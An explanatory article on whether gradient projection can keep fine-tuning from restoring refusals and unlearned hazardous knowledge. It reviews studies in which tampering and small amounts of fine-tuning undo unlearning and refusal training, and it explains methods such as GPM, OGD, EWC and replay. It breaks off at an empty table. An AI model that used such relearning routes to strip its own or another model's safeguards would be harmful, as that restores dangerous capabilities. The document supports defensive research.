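# Can gradient projection stop fine-tuning from restoring suppressed behaviours? The evidence from continual learning

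## How trained behaviours are lost, suppressed and relearned

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. In a language model the input is text, the output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the weights run to billions. Nobody sets them by hand. Developers start from random values, run the network on examples and measure how far the output falls from the desired one with a single number, the loss. They then compute the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Moving every weight slightly the other way lowers the loss. One training step therefore replaces the weights w with

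w − η∇L(w),

where L is the loss, ∇L(w) is its gradient and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the length of the step. Training repeats this thousands or millions of times.

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Fine-tuning then continues training on a much smaller, more specific set of examples. It can turn a general model into a medical assistant, or one that declines to help with weapons. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources by freezing the model's weights and training a small addition to them. For example, if the original weights form a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. At this "rank" of 16, B and A together hold about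 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W.

When a neural network that has learned one task is then trained on another, its accuracy on the first often collapses. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because both tasks use the same weights and the gradient of the new task's loss holds no information about the old task, so nothing stops an update from overwriting what the old task needed. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that looks for remedies. Some methods replay stored examples of the old task during the new training, others penalise changes to weights that mattered for it, and gradient projection restricts the directions in which the weights may move.

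"Direction" has a geometric meaning here. A network with only three weights would be a point in a room, and an update would be an arrow starting at that point. The arrows that lie flat on one sheet of paper through the point form a subspace, because adding two of them or stretching one gives another arrow on the same sheet. Any arrow in the room splits into a part that lies on the sheet and a part at right angles to it. The same arithmetic works for billions of weights. Gradient projection finds a subspace in which movement would disturb the old task and removes the part of every update that lies in it.

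### Hidden, unlearned and never learned

A model can fail to show a behaviour because developers have hidden it, because they have tried to make the model unlearn it, or because the model never learned it. How easily the behaviour comes back depends a good deal on the reason.

In refusal training, developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, so that it declines questions it would otherwise answer. This suppresses the answers but does not target the knowledge behind them.

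Unlearning is training meant to remove a chosen capability or body of knowledge from a finished model. Most methods use a forget set, the examples whose effect unlearning should remove, and a retain set, the examples on which the model should still perform well. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the training step on the forget set, which raises the loss on those examples. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of forget-set answers relative to the original model. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead scrambles the network's internal signals at a chosen layer when the input resembles the forget set.

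In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list safety post-training and capability suppression as separate defences against misuse. Safety post-training teaches a model not to fulfil harmful requests, while capability suppression would remove the dangerous capability altogether. They consider removal ideal, but add that it has so far been technically hard to achieve and might damage too many legitimate uses.

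A model that was never trained on the relevant text has no knowledge from it to suppress or remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the pretraining data to remove biology text that might help in making weapons, then trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. The drawback is that developers must decide to filter before pretraining, the most expensive stage, and can't apply the method to a model that already exists.

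*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) follows earlier work in separating "untraining", which removes the influence of particular examples, from unlearning, which removes a whole concept or capability. Deleting invented biographies that a model learned in a brief fine-tuning run is closer to untraining, while deleting hazardous virology knowledge that pretraining spread across the network is unlearning. The first task is easier, so success at it is weak evidence that a method can do the second.

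A "suppressed behaviour" is a behaviour or capability that training has made a model stop showing, whether the underlying knowledge is gone or only hidden. Relearning is its return, deliberate or accidental, through further fine-tuning.

Refusals and unlearning are products of training, so later training can erode them as it erodes any other skill. This suggests treating the suppression as the old task and any later fine-tuning as the new one, because continual-learning researchers already have methods that let a network learn new tasks without losing old ones. Whether those methods can preserve a suppression depends partly on what the suppression did to the network. Ordinary fine-tuning on other subjects could not bring back knowledge that unlearning had deleted, but if unlearning made only a shallow change that hides the knowledge, a protective method has to block every update that would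 undo that change.

### How often suppressed knowledge comes back

If the fine-tuning text contains the answers to the test questions, a higher score may reflect ordinary learning rather than relearning. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) designed the experiments in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* to address this problem. They used WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. They unlearned that knowledge from zephyr-7b-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights, then fine-tuned it on general public text related to 15 of the questions, after checking that none of the text directly answered any test question. To test the model, they removed the multiple choices from 70 questions, let it complete the answers, and had another language model grade them from 1 to 10. Unlearning had lowered the average grade from 5.92 to between 1.00 and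 1.67, depending on the method. Fine-tuning raised it above 5 in every case. The grades measure how relevant and informative an answer looks, which is weaker evidence than a check of each fact.

The result also holds with a different grader and other unlearning methods. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by measuring accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 0.25, and most of the methods brought the model close to that. They then tried six kinds of tampering with the model's weights or internal signals, several of them forms of fine-tuning. After the most effective attack on each, the models from seven of the eight methods scored between 0.57 and 0.71, compared with 0.70 for the original model. Fine-tuning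 could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps.

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested a larger and newer model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They fine-tuned it only on retained data, the sort an ordinary user might bring. RMU had lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and fine-tuning restored about 7 of them.

| Study | Model and measure | Unlearning method | Before | After unlearning | After fine-tuning or other tampering |
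|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | zephyr-7b-beta, WMDP answers graded 1–10 | Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.2 |
| Hu and colleagues | same | NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 |
| Che and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WMDP biology accuracy | RMU | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Che and colleagues | same | Representation rerouting | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Che and colleagues | same | TAR | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
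| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, WMDP cybersecurity accuracy | RMU | 0.583 | 0.479 | 0.552 |

These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the pattern has exceptions. Hu and colleagues found that an RMU-unlearned model easily regained its multiple-choice accuracy, but they could not effectively get it to complete sentences on the same subjects. A model that regains its test score therefore may not be able to explain the subject.

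Ataee and Triantafillou gave Llama-3.1-8B the same small amount of fine-tuning after each of a range of unlearning methods: five passes over 50 documents from the forget set. RMU had reduced the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions by 48 per cent, and the fine-tuning restored 27 percentage points. After a variant, Adaptive-RMU, it restored 30 points.

Hu and colleagues offer a partial explanation, from a toy experiment, of why fine-tuning on text without the answers can restore them. They had a model memorise lists of common names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then unlearn lists containing the pair until it stopped producing it. Next they fine-tuned the model on passages that stopped at "Anthony" and never contained "Mark". If the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, the model produced it in 8 per cent of tests after 7 steps and in all of them after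 17. If the pair had occurred only once, the model never produced it again. Unlearning had made each name less likely but had not removed the link between them, so making "Anthony" more likely also made "Mark" more likely.

On this account, relearning should work best with text on a related subject, and in the same toy setting unrelated gibberish had only a slight effect. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, dispute the emphasis on subject. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, and made Llama-2-7b-chat unlearn ten of them. Fine-tuning on other facts about those ten did little to restore their names. Fine-tuning on questions about different authors with the same sentence pattern ("What is the full name of the author born in ...?") did much more. They also found that an earlier comparison favouring related subjects had given the related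 texts more training steps. When they reran it with equal steps, most of the advantage disappeared. The two groups measured different things, and both subject and form may well matter. The newer finding poses a practical problem, because a developer who screens fine-tuning data for dangerous topics would not notice a question on a harmless topic that shares its sentence pattern with the unlearned material. Rewording the forget set in many different ways before unlearning reduced the effect of shared sentence patterns.

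Results conflict on whether fine-tuning on general text with no special connection to the forget set restores unlearned knowledge. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reported that fine-tuning on ordinary web pages brought unlearned models' biology scores back to about their original level, in most cases within 100 steps. Huu-Tien and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, fine-tuned their unlearned models on Wikipedia text and found that WMDP scores stayed well below those of the base model.

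Some of the variation may come from which weights the unlearning changed. Chen and colleagues note that in a layer that multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, the gradient for the weight W<sub>ij</sub> contains the input value x<sub>j</sub> as a factor. If that input is zero throughout the fine-tuning data, the weight does not change. An edit confined to weights that only the forgotten material uses should therefore survive fine-tuning on anything else. They tested this by setting such weights to zero in the Qwen model. Cybersecurity accuracy fell to 0.429 and was 0.417 after fine-tuning on retained data, but general knowledge on the MMLU benchmark also dropped substantially, from 0.788 to 0.668. They also note that the protection weakens once the fine-tuning data includes forgotten material, because that material makes the same inputs nonzero again.

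### Comparison with a model that never learned

The strongest evidence that suppression is shallow comes from comparing suppressed models with models that never learned the material. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of a small Llama model on a mixture of TOFU's forget and retain data, then measured how readily each reproduced the forget-set answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.064 to 0.071 for a version that had never trained on the forget set, and from 0.105 to 0.742 for the version unlearned with RMU. Both versions had scored low beforehand and received the same kind of fine-tuning, so nearly all of the difference must come from what was still in the unlearned model's weights.

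O'Brien and colleagues found the same contrast at a larger scale. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise the biology scores of their filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a suppression method applied after training (listed above as representation rerouting). The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, whereas methods applied after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred steps. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied to them in documents, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

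Deeb and Roger (2024) had already reached a similar view by a different method in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on the others. For knowledge from pretraining, the models' accuracy on the other facts was more than 88 per cent of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. They concluded that most of the information had been "hidden, not removed". The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports the broader judgement that unlearning is about as fragile as safety fine-tuning, since both mostly obscure knowledge. Much of what is called unlearning therefore belongs in the category of hidden behaviours.

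A low relearning score can also mislead by making unlearning look more successful than it was. In Ataee and Triantafillou's tests, some models regained almost nothing because unlearning had badly damaged them, and their accuracy on general questions had collapsed too. Others regained nothing because unlearning had barely changed them. In the comparison by Che and colleagues, TAR was the only method that held at 0.36, but the model it produced struggled to write fluently and scored 0.12 on a conversation benchmark where the original scored 0.78.

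A subtler failure is a model that appears to work normally but no longer responds to training of any kind. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) call the ability to learn new tasks plasticity, and argue that a defence should be credited with resisting relearning only after tests show that the model has kept this ability. Several defences simulate a relearning attack and train the model to withstand it. Li and colleagues found that if this training also pulls the model back towards its behaviour before the simulated attack, relearning stays low but accuracy on new tasks drops below that of a model with no defence. When they compared the defended model with a reference copy that had received the same update, deliberate relearning fell by 30.4 points on average and new-task accuracy rose by 3.5. Plasticity is especially important to test in gradient projection, which works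 by blocking updates, because blocking every update would prevent relearning but also stop the model from learning anything new.

### Lost performance and lost knowledge

Continual-learning research also offers evidence that a model may keep the knowledge behind a behaviour it no longer shows. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models that seem to forget a task have lost the knowledge or only stopped using it. To separate the two, they invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They pretrained a model on plain statements about 100,000 of them, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people. This fine-tuning, the old task, taught the model only to answer with facts it had already learned. The new task was to answer questions about 20,000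 people who had not appeared in its earlier training.

Accuracy on the old task fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within the first 150 of more than 60,000 training steps on the new task. To check whether the model still had the old knowledge, Zheng and colleagues took it at various points in this training, retrained it for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. This is a lot of retraining, but the training half did not contain the answers to the test half, so a model without the facts would have scored near zero. After retraining, the model taken at step 150 scored almost 100 per cent on the test half, and the model taken at the end of the new training scored 96 per cent.

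Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They describe performance as the sum of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a given kind of task, and the underlying knowledge. In their experiment, the model lost task alignment almost immediately but kept nearly all of the knowledge. This suggests that a drop in a test score is a poor measure of how much knowledge the weights have lost. The same reasoning applies to suppression. A refusal, or a score of 0.26 after unlearning, shows that the model no longer produces the answer, but the weights may still contain it.

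The study includes a closely parallel safety example. Llama-2-7B-Chat at first refused every harmful request in a standard test. Fine-tuning on ten examples reduced its refusal rate to zero, and fine-tuning on ten refusals then raised it to about 99 per cent. Refusing seems to be an alignment in the study's sense, because it can be lost and restored quickly while the model's knowledge stays much the same. This is a mixed result for anyone trying to preserve a suppression, since the part that needs protection may be small but is also what new training destroys first.

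Several types of continual-learning methods did little to prevent the loss. The table gives each method's percentage accuracy after training on the new task, using the best version that still learned that task almost perfectly.

| Method | How it tries to protect the old task | Old task | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No protection | 11.18 | 99.91 |
| Gradient projection | Removes from each update a direction that undoes the old task | 13.34 | 99.88 |
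| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task | 13.48 | 99.88 |
| LAMOL | Has the model generate imitations of old examples and trains on them | 18.91 | 99.87 |
| Task vector | Subtracts part of the weight change made during new training | 22.60 | 99.41 |
| Freezing | Keeps the bottom seven layers fixed and stops training early | 44.22 | 99.93 |
| Replay | Mixes in 50 per cent of the real old data | 80.62 | 99.88 |

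Freezing keeps the layers nearest the input fixed. Zheng and colleagues had found that these layers contributed most to the loss of the old alignment, and that small shifts in them accumulate through the later layers. Freezing them raised accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 per cent, twice that of any other method that used no old data. More than half of the old answers were still wrong, though, and using real old examples worked far better.

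In the safety example, freezing six layers during the harmful fine-tuning cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 99.8 to 1.15 per cent, while freezing three cut it to about 80. This is evidence that the forgetting in this case was spurious, but Zheng and colleagues say they do not offer freezing as a defence against attackers. However, when they used fine-tuning to teach a model a series of new facts, freezing six layers throughout lowered the success rate from 62 to 51 per cent.

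Gradient projection performed poorly in this study, but the version tested was unusual. Zheng and colleagues ran the early, destructive phase of training ten times, averaged the directions in which the weights moved, and then retrained with that average direction removed from the updates. The ten directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.4, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The old task could be undone in many ways, and removing a single average direction blocked few of them. Applying the projection to every layer gave 9.52 per cent, slightly worse than no protection. Gradient projection usually protects the whole subspace occupied by the old task's inputs, without trying to predict how the damage will happen.

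## How gradient projection keeps old behaviour fixed

Most of a neural network's weights belong to linear layers. A linear layer multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a table of weights, W, and passes on the result, Wx, usually through a simple non-linear function. In a language model, x holds the network's internal signals for one token. Training can change W only in directions that depend on the layer's inputs, and gradient projection relies on this.

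### Updates follow the inputs

Suppose a linear layer should produce the output y for the input x, and the loss is half the squared error, ½‖Wx − y‖². Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, start from the gradient of this loss:

∇L = (Wx − y)xᵀ = δxᵀ.

Here δ is the error, with one number for each output, and xᵀ is the input written as a row. Their product is a table of the same size as W, and every row of it is a copy of x multiplied by one of the errors. The errors determine how far each row of weights moves, but every row moves along x. With several training examples the gradient is a sum,

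δ<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub>ᵀ + δ<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>ᵀ + … + δ<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>ᵀ,

so each row moves within the span of the inputs, meaning all the arrows that one can make by stretching the inputs and adding them together. The result does not depend on the squared error or on there being only one layer. In a deep network δ is the error signal that comes back from the next layer, and a different loss changes only the calculation of δ. Chen and colleagues' observation that a weight does not change when its input is zero follows from the same formula.

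Now take an input x<sub>old</sub> whose output should stay as it is. One training step on a new input x<sub>new</sub> changes the output for x<sub>old</sub> by

−η δ (x<sub>new</sub> · x<sub>old</sub>).

To get the dot product in brackets, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. It is zero when the inputs are at right angles, and then learning about one cannot disturb the other. Real inputs nearly always overlap, so gradient projection removes the overlap from the update. Let the columns of a table M be perpendicular arrows of length 1 that together span the old inputs. Their span is the protected subspace, and the projector is

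P = I − MMᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every arrow unchanged. Multiplying an arrow by P deletes the part of it that lies in the protected subspace. The update becomes −ηδx<sub>new</sub>ᵀP, and its effect on the old output contains the factor Px<sub>old</sub>, which is zero. This is true for any error, any new task and any learning rate. The remaining update lies in the null space of the old inputs, the set of directions in which a change of weights has no effect on the layer's output for them.

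### An example with two weights

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and therefore two weights. The protected input is (1, 0), the new task's input is (0.8, 0.6), and the output for the new input is 1 unit too low. An ordinary gradient step that corrects this adds (0.8, 0.6) to the weights, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1. It also raises the output for the protected input by 0.8.

The projector for this protected input is diag(0, 1), the matrix with 0 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It sets the first entry of the update to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

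| Change to the weights | Change in the protected output | Change in the new output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step: (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1 |
| Projected step: (0, 0.6) | 0 | 0.36 |
| Projected step, 2.8 times as long: (0, 1.67) | 0 | 1 |

Projection slows progress on the new task to 0.36 of the normal rate. The lost 0.64 is the square of 0.8, the cosine of the angle between the two inputs, so learning is slower the more the new input resembles the old one. In this case, a longer step or more steps can make up the difference. If the new input were (1, 0) or any multiple of it, the projected step would be zero and training would have no effect.

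### From one layer to a whole network

Every linear layer needs its own projector, because a change in any one layer could alter the network's final output. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) explains why this keeps a deep network's output for old data fixed. The first layer's input is the old data itself, which does not change, and projection keeps the layer's output for that data the same. The second layer therefore receives the same input as before, and its own projector keeps its output the same too. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, so the final output for the old data stays the same, even though the weights in every layer may have changed a great deal.

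The argument holds only if every part of the network that training changes is protected, because one unprotected layer would send altered signals to all the layers after it. The old inputs must also leave some directions free. Peng and colleagues point out that with realistic amounts of data there may be no free directions, since the inputs usually extend at least slightly in every direction. Practical methods therefore protect the directions that matter most and accept small changes in old behaviour along the rest.

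### Orthogonal Gradient Descent

The methods differ mainly in how they find and store the protected subspace. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) presents OGD, which treats the network as one function of all its weights rather than working layer by layer. In a network that classifies images by giving each class a score, OGD takes an image from the old task and computes the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to every weight. A small change to the weights alters the score most if it is along this gradient and hardly at all if it is at right angles to it.

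After training on a task, OGD computes these gradients for a sample of examples and stores them. First it makes them perpendicular to one another by the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each new vector its components along the vectors already in store. When training on the next task produces a gradient g, OGD subtracts the component of g along each stored vector v:

g̃ = g − Σ<sub>v</sub> (g·v / v·v) v.

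The weights then move along −g̃. Farajtabar and colleagues prove that a small enough step in this direction still reduces the loss on the new task, unless projection has removed the whole gradient. This is because the dot product of −g̃ with the original gradient is −‖g̃‖², which is negative whenever g̃ is not zero.

The method stores gradients of the scores rather than the loss because, when a network has learned an example well, its loss on that example is close to its minimum. The gradient of the loss is then nearly zero and would carry very little information about what to protect.

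Storing the gradients takes a lot of memory because each vector has as many entries as the network has weights. Farajtabar and colleagues stored 200 vectors per task for a small network that recognised handwritten digits. The network had about 90,000 weights, so each task added about 18 million numbers. For a language model with 7 billion weights, 200 vectors would hold 1.4 trillion numbers. The stored gradients also become less accurate as the weights change, because they were computed at the end of the old task.

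### Orthogonal Weight Modification

A layer's inputs are much shorter lists than the gradient of a whole network. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, had already proposed a method that uses them, Orthogonal Weight Modification (OWM). If the columns of a table A are the old inputs to a layer, OWM's projector for that layer is

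P = I − A(AᵀA + αI)<sup>−1</sup>Aᵀ.

The small constant α prevents numerical trouble when AᵀA has no reliable inverse. Computed directly, this formula would require keeping every old input. OWM avoids that by updating P a little at a time with recursive least squares, a technique from signal processing. At the end of a task it runs the training batches through the network once more. For each batch it takes the mean input x̄ to the layer and computes

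k = Px̄ / (1 + x̄ᵀPx̄), then replaces P with P − kx̄ᵀP.

OWM can then discard the batch. It trains normally on the first task, and from the second task on, it multiplies every update by the latest P.

In the two-weight example, one such update with the protected input (1, 0) and α = 0.001 gives almost exactly diag(0.001, 1), apart from a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb. After projection, the ordinary step would move the protected output by 0.0008 instead of 0.8. Because of α, OWM shrinks weight changes along protected directions nearly to zero but does not remove them.

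OWM's memory use does not grow with the number of tasks, because it stores one square matrix per layer, the projector P, with as many rows and columns as the layer has inputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, P is as large as the layer's weight matrix. The time to update P also rises with the square of the number of inputs, and Saha and colleagues criticise the method for slowing training.

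### Gradient Projection Memory

Saha and colleagues' own method, Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), also protects the inputs to each layer but finds the important directions in a single calculation after each task. It runs a random sample of training examples (100 to 300 in their experiments) through the network and records the signals that arrive at each layer, called activations, as the columns of a table R. GPM then uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to find a set of perpendicular directions in R, ordered by how much of the data lies along each. Each direction has a "singular value" that measures this amount.

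The square of a singular value is the energy in its direction, and the energies add up to the total squared size of the activations. GPM keeps the smallest number of directions whose combined energy reaches a chosen share ε of the total. If the singular values are 10, 3 and 1, the energies are 100, 9 and 1, which total 110. The first direction holds 91 per cent of the energy and the first two hold 99 per cent, so with ε = 0.95 GPM keeps two directions and leaves the third free for new updates.

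Saha and colleagues used thresholds between 0.95 and 1. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026), which applies the same idea to models that handle both images and text, uses 0.99. That threshold can leave 1 per cent of the energy outside the protected subspace. Because energy is a squared quantity, a typical old input would then have about a tenth of its length there.

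The directions GPM keeps become the columns of M, and each later training step replaces the gradient ∇L with ∇L − ∇L MMᵀ. After the second task, GPM records a new table of activations and subtracts the part M already covers. It then applies SVD to the remainder and adds just enough new directions to M to reach the threshold again. GPM does not need to keep old examples.

The storage GPM needs depends on how many directions it keeps. In a digit-recognition network of the same size as the one used for OGD, the first layer had 784 inputs, and the first task took up 81 of the 784 possible directions. Even if every direction were protected, M would be only as large as OWM's projector. Updating the memory usually adds little computation. It took between 0.2 and 6 per cent of training time in three experiments and 30 per cent in a fourth, where each task had only a short training run.

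The table compares the three methods. The last column gives figures for the small digit-recognition network after ten tasks. The OGD figure follows from the method's 200 vectors per task, and the others come from Saha and colleagues' measurements.

| Method | What it stores | Calculation at each training step | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGD | Gradients of old outputs, each as long as the whole network | Subtracts the component along every stored gradient | About 180 million |
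| OWM | One square projector per layer | Multiplies the update by the projector | 0.63 million |
| GPM | The main directions of each layer's old inputs | Subtracts the component along those directions | About 0.44 million |

These methods are more alike than their descriptions suggest. Peng and colleagues show that for linear regression, in effect a network with one linear layer, OGD makes the same kind of update as the layer-by-layer methods. This is because the output is the dot product of the weights and the input, so its gradient with respect to the weights is the input. In the two-weight example, OGD would store (1, 0), just as GPM would. They also discuss Adam-NSCL, a 2021 method that adds up a covariance matrix of each layer's inputs, which is a square table recording how the inputs vary together. It then stores the directions with the least energy. These are the directions that remain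 after removing the ones GPM stores to avoid, so in principle the two methods are equivalent.

### Use in language models

Much current work still follows GPM and Adam-NSCL. *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a leading family among methods that don't use old data during training. Other researchers use the same subspace to choose the starting weights of a LoRA adapter, or to constrain direct edits to a model's stored facts.

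*Beyond Retention* (2026) calls it infeasible to compute and store the necessary covariance matrices for large models. It instead uses a small set of reference examples to estimate the important subspace inside the much smaller LoRA addition. "Infeasible" seems too strong for models of moderate size. A covariance matrix for a layer with 4,096 inputs is as large as OWM's projector, so storing one for every layer would take roughly as much memory as a second copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues ran Adam-NSCL on OPT-1.3b, an open language model with 1.3 billion weights, and on part of a version with 6.7 billion, although they trained and protected only one weight matrix in each block of layers.

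Another obstacle is that someone who fine-tunes a published model usually does not have its pretraining data, so they cannot compute which directions its general knowledge occupies. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) tries to estimate the missing information. The problem is smaller when the behaviour to protect is narrow and examples of it are easy to collect.

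### Projection compared with penalties

Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Muon-OGD*, describe projection as the solution of a constrained optimisation problem. Given the new task's gradient G and protected directions C<sub>i</sub>, the aim is to find the update Δ that minimises

G·Δ + (c/2)‖Δ‖², subject to C<sub>i</sub>·Δ = 0 for every i.

The first term rewards progress on the new task, the second penalises long steps, and c sets the balance between them. The solution is the projected gradient multiplied by −1/c. It has no component along any protected direction, however much moving in that direction would help the new task.

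A penalty sets a price on such movement but still allows it. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Zheng and colleagues included in their comparison, trains on

L<sub>new</sub>(w) + (λ/2) Σ<sub>k</sub> F<sub>k</sub>(w<sub>k</sub> − w*<sub>k</sub>)².

Here w*<sub>k</sub> is the old value of weight k, F<sub>k</sub> estimates how much that weight matters to the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) applies EWC to language models and estimates F from squared gradients over 100 batches of text similar to the pretraining data.

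Projection and EWC differ most clearly when the new task directly contradicts the old one. Suppose the protected input (1, 0) should keep giving 0, but the new data has a target of 1 for the same input. With projection, the output stays at 0. With EWC and an importance of 1 on the first weight, the output settles at 1/(1 + λ), which is halfway to the new answer when λ = 1 and a tenth of the way when λ = 9. A stronger penalty brings the output closer to 0 but never holds it at exactly 0.

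EWC also penalises changes to each weight separately, whereas projection restricts directions that may combine many weights. Suppose the protected input is (0.8, 0.6). Moving the weights by (0.6, −0.8) does not affect its output, while moving them by (0.8, 0.6) changes it by 1. If F for each weight is the square of its input, the penalties for these movements are 0.46 and 0.54, before multiplying by λ/2. EWC would therefore penalise the harmless movement almost as much as the harmful one, while projection would block only the harmful one.

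A strong enough penalty can still protect well. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on OPT-1.3b, EWC matched their variant of projection when λ was 400,000, but did worse at settings from 4 to 40,000. With a simpler penalty that treated all weights as equally important, the model forgot as little as it did with their projector but learned less of the new material. The distinction between penalties and projection is also not perfectly sharp, because a projector with a small constant like OWM's α shrinks movement in the protected directions but does not quite eliminate it.

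### Projection compared with replay

Replay places no limit on the direction of an update. Because old data, or a substitute for it, stays in the training mix, any damage to the old behaviour raises the loss and later steps correct it. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) adds a second loss to that of the new task,

L<sub>total</sub> = L<sub>new</sub> + λL<sub>replay</sub>,

and has the model generate the replay examples itself, so it stores none. In a small model that learned four operations on numbers in sequence, this eliminated forgetting. For larger models, *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that replay cut forgetting about threefold during LoRA fine-tuning, and more than sevenfold in combination with a penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities.

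In the two-weight example, replay and projection can reach the same result. If the protected input should give 0 and the new input should give 1, the only weights that satisfy both are (0, 1.67), shown in the last row of the earlier table. Projection reaches these weights without ever changing the protected output, whereas replay may change it in the first step and restore it in later ones. Replay has the advantage of measuring the damage at the current weights, while a projector relies on a record of the old task made before the new training began. However, replay uses part of every training run for old material.

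Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM, 2017) uses stored examples from old tasks to constrain each new gradient. According to *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026), GEM computes the gradient of the loss on each old task's stored examples and takes its dot product with the new gradient. A negative dot product means that the new step would make that old task worse, so GEM replaces the new gradient with the nearest one that has no negative dot product with any old task's gradient. This still allows changes that improve old tasks. OGD is stricter because it tries to prevent any change to the old outputs.

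When no set of weights satisfies both tasks, projection and replay lead to different outcomes. With equal weight on the two contradictory answers for the input (1, 0), replay would train the network to output 0.5. With projection, according to Peng and colleagues, a learner whose old and new tasks share no solution stays with the old task's solutions and fails to learn the new task. They call such methods "obsessed with the past". This is a failure in ordinary continual learning, but it is what a developer would want if the old answer is a refusal and the new training data contains the harmful reply.

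## What changes when the thing protected is a suppression

A projector keeps a layer's outputs fixed for the protected inputs, whether those outputs lead to a correct answer, a refusal or gibberish. In principle, a developer could therefore protect a suppression the same way GPM protects a skill, using forbidden prompts in place of the old task's examples.

In continual learning, the new task is usually unrelated to the old answers, but when the old task is a suppression, the new data may contain the answers that the developer wants the model to withhold.

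The standard of success is also stricter. Keeping 95 per cent of an old skill is a good result for a classifier, but withholding dangerous instructions for 95 phrasings out of 100 is not good enough, because a determined user will look for the other five. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* reports that, even without fine-tuning, simply rewording questions or putting five worked examples before them could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold.

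### Benign, mixed and direct fine-tuning

Three kinds of fine-tuning can weaken a suppression. Benign fine-tuning uses data with no examples of the suppressed behaviour, such as school maths problems. Mixed fine-tuning uses mostly ordinary data with some harmful examples, which a user may have planted or overlooked. Direct relearning trains the model on the suppressed material.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat became less safe even after training on benign data from Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated refusal training as the old task and compared benign with mixed data. They trained Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on maths problems, film-review sentiment or Python programming. In the mixed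 runs, one in ten examples was a harmful request with a harmful answer.

They tested the projection method A-GEM, a variant of GEM that needs less computation, and the replay method DER (dark experience replay). DER stores refusals along with the model's original output scores for them, and penalises changes to those scores. The table gives the harmful score, the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that a judge model marked unsafe.

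| Method | Maths, benign | Maths, mixed | Sentiment, benign | Sentiment, mixed | Code, benign | Code, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
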